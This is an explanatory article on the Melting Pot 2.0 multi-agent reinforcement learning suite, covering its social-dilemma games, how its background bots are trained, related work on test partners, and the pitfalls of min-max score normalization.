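Clean Up shows how a set of scenarios can test one dilemma in several ways. Seven players live beside an apple orchard and a river, and each apple is worth 1 to whoever picks it. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, which slows the growth of apples and, above a certain level, stops it. Players can clean only a small patch of river in front of them, so they have to leave the orchard to do it. They can also zap each other, which removes the victim for 50 steps.

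A clean river is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped clean it. While one player cleans the river, the others pick the apples that the cleaning made possible. In the short term, each player does best by staying in the orchard and letting someone else clean, which makes the game a social dilemma.

Version 2.0 has nine scenarios for this game.

| No. | Focal players + bots | What the bots do | Best focal response |
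|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 4 | Spend most of their time cleaning, whatever the visitors do | Only eat |
| 1 | 4 + 3 | Only eat | All clean together, then return before the bots have eaten everything |
| 2 | 3 + 4 | Clean for 200 steps, eat for 200, and repeat | Clean while the bots eat and eat while they clean |
| 3 | 3 + 4 | The same, but eat first | The same, without starting a fight in the first 200 steps |
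| 4 | 6 + 1 | Cleans when at least two others are cleaning | Two players clean to start the bot, then at least one stays beside it |
| 5 | 5 + 2 | Clean when at least three others are cleaning | Three players clean to start the bots, which then do nearly enough on their own |
| 6 | 6 + 1 | Cleans when at least three others are cleaning | Three players clean to start the bot, then at least one stays beside it |
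| 7 | 2 + 5 | Clean when at least three others are cleaning | Get the bots started, then only eat |
| 8 | 6 + 1 | As in 4, but starts by cleaning for at least 200 steps | Clean some of the time, so that the bot carries on |

No fixed behavior does well in all of these scenarios. Cleaning is wasted effort beside the altruistic residents of scenario 0, but a population that only eats gets almost nothing in scenario 1. In scenario 3, the bots seem to free-ride for the first 200 steps, so agents that stop cooperating as soon as someone else doesn't cooperate do badly.

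Agapiou and colleagues call the bots that wait for three cleaners "suspicious". These bots make a group invest before it sees any return, and the investment can look wasteful because apples grow best when two players clean at once. In 2021 the suspicious bots waited for only two cleaners, and Leibo and colleagues describe a problem this caused in a group of six focal players and one bot. Two focal players clean, the bot joins them, and one focal player sees that three is one too many and goes back to the orchard. The bot then sees only one other cleaner and leaves too, and a single cleaner cannot keep the river clean. The focal players do better if they accept having three cleaners.

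The description of scenario 7 cannot be right, because it recommends that at least three focal players clean once at the start and the scenario has only two. Two would be enough with the 2021 bots. Similarly, the description of one scenario in Gift Refinements, a game about giving tokens, mistakenly advises looking for a partner who is mining gold. Anyone who plans to draw conclusions from a particular scenario should watch its bots play first.

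In Externality Mushrooms, selfish actions do immediate damage. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all players, so each gets 0.4 in a five-player game. A blue one gives 3, split among everyone except the eater. Red mushrooms are the best choice for any individual, but green and blue ones keep the supply growing, and a group that eats only red ones runs out of mushrooms.

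### Opponents and teammates

Running with Scissors turns rock-paper-scissors into a matrix game with payoffs of +10, 0 and −10. Since no option is best in general, agents can only gain an advantage by predicting what their opponents will do. Some bots always pick the same object. Another always chooses whatever would have beaten the focal player's previous choice. An agent that works this out can win every later encounter by cycling from rock to scissors to paper, because the bot brings paper after rock, rock after scissors and scissors after paper. A third type of bot watches what the focal player collects and tries to counter it. An agent can beat this bot with a feint, by starting to collect rock, letting the bot go for paper and then switching to scissors.

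In Paintball, two teams colour the ground with their beams. Players can survive more hits while standing on their own team's colour and cannot cross the other team's. In Capture the Flag, a team scores by bringing the enemy flag home, and in King of the Hill by keeping at least 80% of a central area in its colour. In some King of the Hill scenarios, the bots wait at the enemy's starting point and zap players as they appear. The defence recommended in 2021 was to run straight for the hill, forcing the attackers to come back.

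Two other conflict games give the sides different abilities. In Predator Prey, a predator can't eat its target if the prey nearby outnumber the predators. Prey are therefore safer in herds, but one that leaves the herd reaches food first. In Hidden Agenda, four crewmates collect gems while one impostor tries to freeze them. The impostor knows everyone's role, but the crewmates have to work out which player is the impostor and vote that player off.

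Among the games of shared interest, Collaborative Cooking has the most maps. Players put tomatoes in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. On the map called Forced, the partners cannot reach each other's side of the kitchen, so neither can serve a dish alone. On Cramped, they mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. The bots are skilled chefs, half-trained ones, or partners that never move. With a partner that never moves, the focal player has to cook alone. Agapiou and colleagues gave no intermediate rewards for steps such as filling the pot, although most earlier research did, and they blame this for agents' poor results. Low scores on these maps are therefore hard to interpret, because agents that never learn to make soup can't show whether they cooperate with strangers.

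The Chemistry games also mix cooperation and exploration. In two of the four versions, players can hold a "distractor" molecule that gives a small, steady reward, and agents that find it often never discover the more rewarding reactions. These versions suit studies of exploration in groups but are a poor choice for measuring social skill alone.

In Pure Coordination, players commit to one of three colours, and two players who meet score 1 if their colours match and 0 if they differ. No colour is better than another. All players look identical, so an agent cannot build up a reputation. In some scenarios, seven bots agree on a colour and later switch to another, and the focal player has to notice and follow. In Rationalizable Coordination, the colours are worth 1, 2 and 3. A focal player among seven bots that always choose the colour worth 1 should choose it too, because choosing the colour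 worth 3 would earn nothing. This scenario distinguishes agents that can adapt to a bad convention from those that only know which convention is best.

Daycare tests whether an agent can work out what its partner wants. A parent can reach every fruit but cannot tell which kind the child eats. The child knows, but it can only reach fruit on shrubs and cannot tell trees from shrubs. If the child eats nothing for 200 steps, it throws a 100-step tantrum, during which the parent cannot get any reward. A child bot shows which fruit it wants by repeatedly trying to pick one it cannot reach, and the focal parent has to recognise this.

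### Shared apples and private walls

Commons Harvest tests restraint. Apples grow in patches, and how fast an eaten apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

A player with a patch to itself would have no reason to eat the last apple, except near the end of the episode. With other players around, someone else may eat the apple if the player leaves it.

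The three maps differ in how players can protect a patch. On Open, anyone can reach every patch, so everyone needs to show restraint, and the group needs some way to keep out greedy visitors, such as zapping them when they come close. On Closed, the apples are in rooms that one player can defend. A player who holds the door is the only one harmed by its own overeating, so agents learn restraint much more easily. On Partnership, a room has two entrances, so two players have to guard one each and trust each other not to strip the patches. In one scenario, a lone focal player has to share the room with an unfamiliar bot that guards its door and harvests sustainably. In another, both players who start inside are focal, so agents can do well by trusting only those they trained with. Of the three maps, only Partnership tests trust in a stranger, and only in its visitor scenarios.

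Factory of the Commons reduces overuse to a choice between two machines. One turns a blue cube into an apple and a new cube, while the other uses up the cube and produces two apples. The supply of cubes never renews itself.

In Territory, players claim walls by painting them in their own colour. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then gives its owner reward at a rate of 0.01 per step. Players can paint over each other's walls or attack with a zapping beam. Two hits permanently destroy a wall or remove a player for the rest of the episode, and a removed player's walls become free to claim. Peace therefore preserves the walls that produce reward, but a successful attack can greatly increase the attacker's own reward.

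On the map called Rooms, each player starts in a separate room, which suggests an obvious border. On Open, nine players start together in an empty area some distance from the walls and have to work out for themselves how to divide the territory. Inside Out generates a new maze for every episode, so its five players have to settle new borders each time.

Territory also has two scenarios that are most useful together. In one, a bot that does nothing joins the focal players. In the other, one focal player joins a group of such bots and could claim nearly everything. A population might do well in the first by behaving as it always does. If it then does poorly in the second, it probably never noticed that the bot in the first was harmless.

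### Whose convention, and which partner?

In Allelopathic Harvest, the players need to agree on a colour of berry, but they disagree about which. The map has 348 plants, 116 of each colour at the start. An unripe berry ripens with probability 0.000005 × b per step, where b is the number of plants of its colour. If every berry is unripe and there are r red, g green and u blue plants, the expected number that ripen in one step is

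0.000005 × (r² + g² + u²).

With equal numbers of each colour, this is about 0.20 berries per step. With a single colour it is about 0.61, three times as many. Players get a reward of 2 for a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other. Suppose a player who prefers green gets the same share of the berries in either case. In the mixed field, eating all colours equally gives an average reward of 1.33 per berry. In an all-red field, each berry gives only 1, but there are three times as many, so the player earns 2.25 times as much. Players therefore benefit even when the field becomes a colour they don't prefer, though they would earn twice as much if it became their favourite. Replanting also takes time away from eating, so everyone is tempted to leave it to others.

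Bach or Stravinsky is a small matrix game with the same conflict. Two players who meet get 3 and 2 if both choose Bach, 2 and 3 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if their choices differ. The focal player should give in to bots that never change their choice and alternate with bots that take turns.

Fruit Market adds prices. Apple farmers harvest apples more easily but get more reward from bananas, and the reverse is true of banana farmers. Players can post offers such as two apples for one banana, and a trade goes through when two players within range make matching offers. A single focal farmer among eleven bots has to discover the going price and sell at it.

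Partner choice matters most in Boat Race, where six players cross a river in pairs eight times to reach apples. Before each race, they have 75 steps to line up with a partner. In the boat, each can paddle or flail. If both paddle together, the boat moves one place every three steps. If either flails, the boat has a 10% chance of moving each step, and a partner who was paddling loses 0.5 reward. In the most interesting scenario, the lone focal player can choose from one partner who paddles and four who flail. It can try a different partner in each race until it finds the paddler, or it can sit facing the other boats during the first race, watch who paddles and choose that player from then on. An agent that does the latter shows that it can learn about strangers by watching them, without first pairing with each one.

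In both Coop Mining and Gift Refinements, players can earn more by cooperating. In Coop Mining, a player can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, while gold gives a reward of 8 to each of exactly two players who strike it within three steps of each other. In Gift Refinements, when a player gives away a raw token, the receiver gets three refined ones. A token can be refined twice, so one raw token can become nine, and all tokens have the same value when eaten. Exchange requires trust, because the first giver ends up with nothing if the receiver keeps everything.

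### What agents have to see and remember

All these skills depend on the agent making sense of its view. The view is usually an 88-by-88-pixel image with three colour values per pixel, or 23,232 numbers per step. Nothing in the image is labelled, so agents have to learn what an apple or another player looks like while they learn how to respond to it.

The 11-by-11-square window also hides most of the map. On the 29-by-30 map of Allelopathic Harvest, it covers about 14% of the squares. The window is only 5 by 5 squares in Running with Scissors: One Shot, so watching an opponent takes time that the agent could spend collecting. In Clean Up, a player far from the river can't see how many others are cleaning, which it needs to know when the bots are suspicious reciprocators. Memory is therefore as important as sight. To retaliate against the right player or return to a good partner, an agent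 has to link what it sees now to something it saw hundreds of steps earlier.

Agents can track other players' past behaviour more easily in some games than in others. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player who replants a berry takes on the berry's colour until the player's next visible action. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, players kept their colours throughout an episode, so agents could recognise them. The colours changed between episodes, so reputations did not carry over. In Pure Coordination, everyone looks the same, so agents can only follow the group.

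These demands make it harder to tell why a population failed. An agent that defects on a reciprocator may be ruthless, may have forgotten who its partner is, or may never have learned to recognise the objects. Comparing related scenarios helps a little, as with the harmless neighbours in Territory. The two-player Repeated games at least remove the need to tell partners apart, so they are a sensible place to start testing how agents treat different kinds of partner.

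### What the suite leaves out

Leibo and colleagues name language as the largest area of multi-agent research that their games leave out, along with turn-based games and games that involve physics. They saw no reason scenarios with language could not be added later. Version 2.0 comes close to communication in several games. A child in Daycare can point, farmers can post offers, and the players of Hidden Agenda can see one another's votes, but nobody can talk. This limits Hidden Agenda in particular, because people playing hidden-role games usually spend most of their time accusing one another and defending themselves, while a crewmate here can only vote.

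The lack of language also changes what it means to solve a social dilemma. People who share a fishery or a pasture can promise, threaten, complain or draw up rules. Agents in Commons Harvest can only move and fire a zapping beam, so they have to convey "leave that apple" by example or by force. Results on such maps don't show whether agents can negotiate, or whether a population that failed would have succeeded with a few words. Researchers who want to study promises or persuasion need a different test.

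## Building the background players

The bots in a scenario have to behave as the designer intended, and keep doing so beside focal players they have never met. Leibo and colleagues build them in three steps:

1. Specification: the designer decides what the bot should do and chooses events in the game to reward or punish.
2. Training: the bot learns from those rewards by reinforcement learning, in the company of other bots.
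3. Quality control: the designer runs 10 to 30 episodes in which the bot plays with fixed bots, some familiar to it and some not. If it doesn't do what its rewards encouraged, the designer rejects it.

### Rewards that focal agents never get

A substrate sends a signal whenever something notable happens, such as a player zapping another player or eating an apple. The signal can depend on who was involved and where it happened, and the designer can attach a reward to any of these events.

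Focal agents have a harder task because they learn only from the image and the game's own reward. In Clean Up, for example, an agent has to connect its trip to the river with a slightly fuller orchard many steps later. A designer training a background bot to clean can instead reward it each time it removes some dirt. Ordinary learning algorithms can then produce a reliable cleaner, even though the same algorithms may never learn to clean from the game's reward alone.

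The designers also have ways to steer a bot without changing its reward. These examples come from the 2021 and 2022 versions of the suite:

| Bots | How the designers obtained the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Capture the Flag teams | Rewards of 1 for zapping an opponent, 2 for zapping the flag carrier, 3 for returning their own flag, 5 for picking up the enemy flag and 25 for capturing it, with −25 when the enemy captures theirs |
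| King of the Hill players who wait at the enemy's starting point | A reward of 1 for removing an opponent while their own team holds the hill |
| Commons Harvest pacifists | The normal reward for apples, minus a penalty for every use of the zapping beam |
| Commons Harvest players who are quick to zap | The normal reward, but in training groups with other bots that earned extra for zapping |
| Allelopathic Harvest players who plant green | Selection from a larger set of trained agents, based on how much green they planted |
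| Half-trained chefs in Collaborative Cooking | Copies of the skilled chefs saved at an earlier point in training |

Any bot can overfit to its training partners, just as a focal agent can. Leibo and colleagues therefore include some partners likely to resemble future focal agents. For Running with Scissors, they trained the rock, paper and scissors specialists alongside "free" bots that received the game's normal reward. Partners of this kind usually don't appear in the finished scenario.

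### The puppet: one network, several goals

Some behaviour is hard to describe with a single reward. In one Coins scenario, the bot leaves the focal player's coins alone until the focal player has taken three of the bot's coins within 150 steps. It then spends 75 steps going after the focal player's coins and another 75 taking any coin it finds, before returning to cooperation. Rewarding the bot for taking coins would make it take them all the time.

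The designers create complex behaviour with a method they call the puppet. A neural network learns several simple behaviours, and a short hand-written program selects which one to use at each moment.

The program tells the network what to do through a goal, written as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen goal. With two goals, "clean" could be (1, 0) and "eat" could be (0, 1). The network turns this vector into a list of learned numbers, e, called an embedding, which it uses in two ways. It feeds e into its memory along with what it has extracted from the image, and it uses e to decide how to mix several sub-policies. If π_z(a | x) is the probability that sub-policy z gives to action a after observations x, the bot acts according to

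π(a | x) = Σ α_z · π_z(a | x), summed over the sub-policies z, with α_z = exp(e_z) / Σ exp(e_k), summed over every k.

The weights α_z are positive and add up to 1. Suppose there are two sub-policies and the "clean" goal has the embedding (2, 0), which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first sub-policy fires the cleaning beam with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, the bot fires it with probability 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.80.

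The network learns the embeddings from experience, without the designers assigning sub-policies to goals. Two goals can therefore share a sub-policy if both need the same skill, such as finding a way around the map.

During training, the goal changes at random intervals and the bot earns reward only for events that match the current goal. This prepares it for sudden goal changes in a test, when it may have to leave the orchard and head for the river. Agapiou and colleagues describe a version in which each goal also has its own value function, an estimate of the reward still to come, and its own rescaling of rewards, because otherwise a goal that produces rewards often could distort the estimates for one that produces them rarely.

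The hand-written layer does no learning. For the Clean Up bot that helps only when others do, it needs just two rules:

- If at least two other players are cleaning, set the goal to "clean".
- Otherwise, set the goal to "eat".

At the start of an episode nobody is cleaning, so the bot picks apples. When two focal players start cleaning the river, the count of cleaners, which excludes the bot, reaches two. The goal then changes to (1, 0), and the bot joins them. If one of the two goes back to the orchard, the count drops to one and the bot leaves the river too.

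Small changes to the rules produce bots that behave differently, without retraining the network. Raising the threshold to three gives the "suspicious" bot, and setting the goal to "clean" for the first 200 steps gives one that starts out cooperative. A rule based on elapsed time instead of a count would produce a player that takes turns.

The bots' goals depend on events in the game, so a bot deep in the orchard can react to cleaning it cannot see. A focal player in the same spot would have to walk over and look. Using game events makes the bot's behaviour consistent, which a test needs, but it also gives the bot more information than any ordinary player has.

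### Partners for a skill that no agent had learned

In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two players have to trust each other to defend an apple room with two entrances. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that the best agents of the time had great difficulty learning this kind of trust. To test for it, they needed bots that could act as trustworthy partners, but they could not get them by training agents on the game itself.

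The designers solved this with an invisible line down the middle of the room. During training, a bot lost reward whenever it crossed the line, so it learned to stay on one side. Each half then had, in effect, a single entrance, like the rooms on the Closed map, where agents reliably learn to guard the door and leave enough apples to regrow. The designers removed the penalty for testing, but the bots no longer learn at that stage, so they stay on their own side. A focal agent in the room therefore has a partner that guards one door, harvests sparingly and leaves the other half alone.

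Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that these bots don't understand trust in any general sense. The bots are good enough to test whether a focal agent can do its part beside a reliable partner. They would be a poor choice for studying how trust grows or breaks down, because their restraint comes from the imaginary wall and not from how their partner treats them. The method also worked only because the Closed map offered an easier problem with nearly the same solution, which designers won't always have.

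### How bots go wrong

Unusual behaviour by a focal agent can disrupt a background bot. In the Collaborative Cooking scenarios with skilled chef bots, an agent that chose its actions at random scored higher than any trained focal agent. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the random agent stayed out of the chef's way, while the trained agents interfered with it. Many human cooks could probably have worked around this interference, but the bots could not, so a low score in these scenarios partly reflects the limits of the bots.

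Quality control can easily miss such problems because the candidate bots play only with other bots and the check covers few episodes. If a fault appears in one episode out of twenty, a check of ten episodes will miss it about 60% of the time, and a check of thirty will miss it about 21% of the time.

Some bots play so well that learning against them is nearly impossible. Agapiou and colleagues used a basic actor-critic algorithm to train exploiters, agents that practise directly on one test scenario. In three King of the Hill scenarios and five scenarios of the two-player Running with Scissors, the exploiters did no better than random play. Leibo and colleagues had seen similar failures in 2021 and attributed them to exploiters facing an expert from the first episode, whereas in self-play all the opponents start as beginners and improve together. However, exploiters trained with OPRE did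 very well against the Running with Scissors bots.

The range of background players is also narrow. Most bots come from the same few learning algorithms that the designers used for their baseline focal agents, and each behaves in a way that a designer thought of. Clean Up has altruists, free riders, turn-takers and reciprocators, but no bot that cleans for some neighbours but not others.

Public bots can distort results even when nobody breaks the rule against training on them. A researcher might try twenty versions of an algorithm and publish the one with the best scenario scores. That version would have been selected using the test, even though no agent had trained on it. Agapiou and colleagues did not use scenario scores to tune their baselines, but they did use the returns that exploiters earned by playing with the test bots, so their tuning was not entirely separate from the test. The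 2023 contest dealt with the problem by using new scenarios that entrants could not see.

### People and copies of people

The most direct test of agents that will work with people uses human partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) recruited 119 participants to play with a new agent and two baseline agents. The new agent earned significantly higher team scores than both baselines, and participants rated it higher than one of them on fluency and trust. The experimenters had to remove games with inactive players and survey answers from people who failed trap questions. Such studies are expensive, and other researchers can't rerun them with the same partners.

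A cheaper approach is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded human play. The clones are reusable, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn that clones don't fully reproduce how people behave. Their paper, *ZSC-Eval*, presents a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination.

*JaxAHT* (2026) is a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, or cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without planning together first. It uses clones for Overcooked, the cooking game on which Melting Pot's kitchens are modelled. For a food-gathering game, its developers collected 1,299 games from 180 people and trained a partner with reinforcement learning, constrained to stay close to human play. For Hanabi, they refer researchers to AH2AC2, a 2025 benchmark whose partners learned from about 100,000 human games. Researchers can download Melting Pot's bots and train against them, but AH2AC2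 offers its partners only through an online evaluation service.

### Partners selected for variety

Wang and colleagues automate much of the designer's work. Their method, like Melting Pot's, rewards events, but a computer draws the rewards at random. A partner's reward is

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m,

where r is the game's normal reward, φ_j is 1 when event j happens and 0 otherwise, and w_j is a random weight. One partner might get extra reward for picking up plates, for instance. The normal reward r stops partners from sabotaging the task, and limits on the size and number of the weights rule out very strange behaviour. Each partner trains together with a teammate that receives only r. That teammate becomes an approximate best response, the policy that earns the most beside this partner.

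Many of the partners this produces are redundant. Wang and colleagues select a varied subset by comparing the best response to each partner, rather than the partners themselves. A partner that stands still and one that runs in circles behave differently, but both leave their teammate to cook alone, so testing with both adds little.

To measure variety, they count how often each event happens when a best response plays with its partner. The counts for partner i form a vector θᵢ, and the similarity of partners i and j is K_ij = θᵢ · θⱼ. The variety of the set is the determinant of the matrix K. For two partners this is

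det K = (θ₁ · θ₁)(θ₂ · θ₂) − (θ₁ · θ₂)².

If θ₁ and θ₂ are both (1, 0), the determinant is 0, so the second partner adds nothing. The determinant is 0.64 if θ₂ is (0.6, 0.8) and 1 if θ₂ is (0, 1). The method samples many subsets of partners and keeps the one with the largest determinant. It then adds earlier versions of the chosen partners to cover lower levels of skill. A good teammate earns about half as much with these earlier versions as with the chosen partners.

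Wang and colleagues had people play with agents from five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens, ranked the methods by the results, and compared this ranking with those from other test partners. A correlation of 1 means the same order:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Clones of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

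This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only five methods to rank, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation to 0.90. Self-play ranked last with every type of partner, so the comparison depends on the order of the other four.

The approach does not carry over directly to Melting Pot, because all of the approach's partners want the task done, and none of them free-rides or exploits a generous teammate. Selecting by best response would also discard some distinctions that Melting Pot keeps. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios with grim reciprocators would look almost identical, since the best response in each is to cooperate for most or all of the episode. Wang and colleagues add that someone still has to choose the events by hand, and that these may not capture everything real partners do.

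Later work has adopted the method or built on similar ideas. *CooT* (2025), which trains agents to adapt to a partner during play, selects its test partners this way and uses ten partners for most kitchens. *JaxAHT* combines hand-written partners with others trained by several algorithms or based on human data. It argues that without a standard set, researchers design their own test partners and rarely check how varied they are, so their results can't be compared.

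To check its partners' quality, *JaxAHT* estimates the highest return any agent can achieve with each one. An agent trained from scratch against a single partner often falls short of that return, as Melting Pot's exploiters do. *JaxAHT* therefore tests every trained best response with every partner and keeps the highest result for each partner, which sometimes comes from an agent trained with a different one.

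Two other projects separate the test from training in different ways. *ConventionPlay* (2026) builds test partners independently of any training population, including hand-coded ones that can follow only some conventions. One plays tit-for-tat in a repeated matrix game but copies its partner's move only if that move is in its limited repertoire. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) holds back both teammates and kitchen layouts and tests them on separate tracks, whereas Melting Pot holds back only the players.

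### Partners written or played by language models

A language model can write a bot as an ordinary computer program. *PopGen* (2026) compares two ways of turning a written description of behaviour into a partner. The model writes either code that controls the partner directly or a reward function for training a neural network. The second approach is close to an automated version of Melting Pot's first two steps. The directly written programs followed the descriptions more faithfully, with an average adherence score of 0.66, and took less time to produce. Agents that trained with them also earned more reward with held-out partners in all four environments. The experiment used the generated partners for training, but faithfulness to a description matters at least as much in a test.

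*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) has a language model write Python policies for social dilemmas that play out over many steps. An automatic check blocks programs that try to use files or the network, and a short trial run catches crashes. If a program fails either one, the model gets the error message and tries again. All players run the same program, so no player meets an unfamiliar co-player, but a similar process could produce background players for a test. Someone would still have to check their behaviour, because a program can run without errors and do the wrong thing.

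A language model can also play the partner. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) compared two models, LLaMA 3.1 and Mixtral 8x22B, with 30 people in a grid game based on Stag Hunt. Like the people, the models shifted between cautious and risky choices, but they could not fully match human adaptability.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as a test partner, prompted to be agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. These prompts were meant to produce cooperative handovers, assertive starts on new tasks and cautious waiting, respectively. The study's own method averaged 186.9 points with these partners, against 158.6 for the best of three rival methods. Writing such prompts is easier than verifying that the model follows them, so before a "neurotic" partner is used in a test, someone should count how often it actually waits.

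## Turning raw returns into comparable scores

Every scenario produces a focal per-capita return, but the scale of returns differs from game to game. In one King of the Hill scenario in Leibo and colleagues' 2021 experiments, A3C agents earned −895.0 and V-MPO agents earned 627.8. In the two-player Running with Scissors scenarios, every return lay between −0.02 and 0.39. An average of raw returns would therefore rank the algorithms almost entirely by their King of the Hill results. Multiplying all the rewards in a game by 100 would also give that game 100 times the influence on the average, without changing how to play it well.

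### Two reference agents

Leibo and colleagues put all scenarios on one scale with min-max normalization:

score = (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low).

A population's score in a scenario is (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low), where R is its return and R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest returns that any agent in the comparison earned there. The worst agent therefore scores 0 and the best scores 1.

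Leibo and colleagues intended the random agent, which picks every action with equal probability, to mark the bottom of the scale and the exploiter to mark the top. The exploiter trains on the test scenario itself for up to a billion steps and learns only from its own reward.

Scenario 0 of the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma shows the scale working as intended. One focal player joins seven bots that nearly always cooperate. A3C agents earned 30.9, random agents 1.9 and exploiters 55.7, so A3C's score is

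(30.9 − 1.9) / (55.7 − 1.9) = 29.0 / 53.8 = 0.54.

A3C agents got a little over half of the way from acting blindly to having practised with these very bots.

In scenario 2 of Commons Harvest: Closed, four focal players join twelve bots that are quick to zap. A3C agents earned 44.0. The random agent and the exploiter both earned 0.0, so the two references alone would give a range of zero and no score at all. The best agent was V-MPO with 81.2, and A3C's score is

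(44.0 − 0.0) / (81.2 − 0.0) = 0.54.

The 0.54 compares A3C only with another algorithm in the experiment. Nobody knows whether 81.2 is close to the highest return a visitor could earn there, so A3C may be halfway to that maximum or a tenth of the way. The two scores are also high for nearly opposite behavior, the first for taking advantage of cooperators and the second for securing a patch of apples and harvesting it sparingly.

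### When the references fail

Agapiou and colleagues list the scenarios in version 2.0 where the exploiter did no better than the random agent:

| Game | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Clean Up | 1 |
| Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric, Circuit, Cramped and Figure Eight | 2 on each map |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 3 |
| Paintball: King of the Hill | 0, 1 and 3 |
| Predator Prey: Random Forest | 3 |
| Running with Scissors: Repeated | 0 to 4 |
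| Territory: Inside Out | 1 |

That makes 16 of more than 250 scenarios. In these, the top of the scale is the result of the best tested population, except in the five Running with Scissors scenarios, where an exploiter trained with OPRE was used instead. Agapiou and colleagues say this makes the scores look "artificially high".

Strong bots explain some of these failures, but not the one in Clean Up. In its scenario 1 the bots never clean, and an exploiter that learns only from its own reward does not learn to clean either. The exploiter earned 0.0 in the 2021 version, so V-MPO agents trained on the group's average reward got a perfect score of 1 with less than a sixth of their self-play return. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share reward within the group would give a better upper bound in such games.

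The list leaves out exploiters that earn more than the random agent but less than the agents under test. In scenario 0 of the 2021 Commons Harvest: Closed, for example, the exploiter earned 36.1 and V-MPO earned 96.8. A score of 1 can also be a modest achievement. In scenario 0 of King of the Hill, V-MPO scored 1 with a return of −3.2, which is about a draw. The random agent and the exploiter both earned −990.4, and A3C earned −969.5.

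In Coins, the random agent that sets the bottom of the scale can make uncooperative agents' scores misleadingly high. Agents that steal each other's coins usually end up with returns near zero, and agents that cooperate earn a lot, but the random agent has a large negative return. If the random agent earns −90, the tested agents earn 0 and the best agent earns 10, the tested agents score 90/100 = 0.9, though they have not learned to cooperate. Agapiou and colleagues watched their agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate in Coins, despite strong normalized scores in all of its scenarios.

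Collaborative Cooking has the opposite problem. The random agent scores highest in scenario 0, so the scale there mostly measures how little an agent interferes with the skilled bots. The 2021 suite had a similar problem. In scenario 0 of the kitchen called Passable, the returns were 268.0 for the exploiter, 252.2 for A3C, 247.8 for the random agent and 161.5 for V-MPO, the lowest. Min-max normalization gives A3C 0.85, but it also gives the random agent 0.81. A3C agents earned 0.0 when they played only with each other, so the bots must have done nearly all the cooking.

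### A scale that moves

Since the best and worst agents define the scale, an agent's score can change when another agent is added. If a new agent earned 160 in the Commons Harvest scenario above, A3C's score would fall from 0.54 to 0.28 and V-MPO's from 1 to 0.51. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a new agent that earned 40 would not change the others' scores, because the exploiter's 55.7 would still be the highest return.

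The shift can even reverse the order of two agents whose own returns have not changed. The next table compares A3C and OPRE on the same Commons Harvest scenario and on scenario 4 of King of the Hill, first with V-MPO included and then without it. The random agent earned the lowest return in both scenarios, 0.0 in Commons Harvest and −144.8 in King of the Hill.

| | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
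| Return in Commons Harvest: Closed, scenario 2 | 44.0 | 34.4 | 81.2 |
| Return in King of the Hill, scenario 4 | −44.6 | −12.2 | 402.4 |
| Mean score, V-MPO included | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Mean score, V-MPO left out | 0.88 | 0.89 | |

Including V-MPO shrinks the gap between OPRE and A3C much more in King of the Hill than in Commons Harvest. That removes most of OPRE's advantage and leaves A3C ahead.

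The remedy is to fix the references once and let later agents score above 1 or below 0. Research on Atari video games usually does this, scoring a random agent 0 and an average human player 1. But fixed references can produce extreme values. With the random agent at 0 and the exploiter at 1, V-MPO's score in the Passable kitchen would be (161.5 − 247.8) / (268.0 − 247.8) = −4.3. If it scored 0.5 in each of seven other scenarios, its mean over all eight would be −0.1.

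### Hidden weights in the average

Melting Pot's summary figures are average scores over each substrate's scenarios, and an overall ranking averages these figures over substrates. Averaging within each substrate first keeps a substrate with many scenarios from dominating the ranking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), a study of agents on modified Atari games, averages each game's variants first for the same reason.

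Averaging first within each substrate and then across substrates implicitly assigns a weight to every scenario. With 49 equally weighted substrates, each of Clean Up's nine scenarios counts for 1/441 of the total, and each of the six scenarios in the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma counts for 1/294. The seven Collaborative Cooking maps together make up a seventh of the total, seven times Clean Up's share, and the 15 matrix games make up 31%. Grouping related substrates before averaging would give different weights, but the researcher would have to defend the grouping. Leibo and colleagues concede that any ranking of agents depends on how much each scenario contributes, and they describe their own evaluation as a simple one among many options.

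Normalization also gives scenarios different weights, because it divides every difference in return by the scenario's range. In scenario 0 of the 2021 Running with Scissors, OPRE earned 0.02, V-MPO 0.01 and the other agents about zero. OPRE therefore scores 1 and V-MPO about 0.5, so a difference of 0.01, the smallest the published table can show, becomes half the scale.

### The interquartile mean

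Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean for summarizing many scores. It is the average of the scores from all tasks and training runs after dropping the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, so a few extreme values have little effect. In the example with one score of −4.3 and seven of 0.5, the interquartile mean is 0.5.

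The median resists outliers too, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it varies much more from one set of training runs to the next. It also would not change even if nearly half of the scores were zero.

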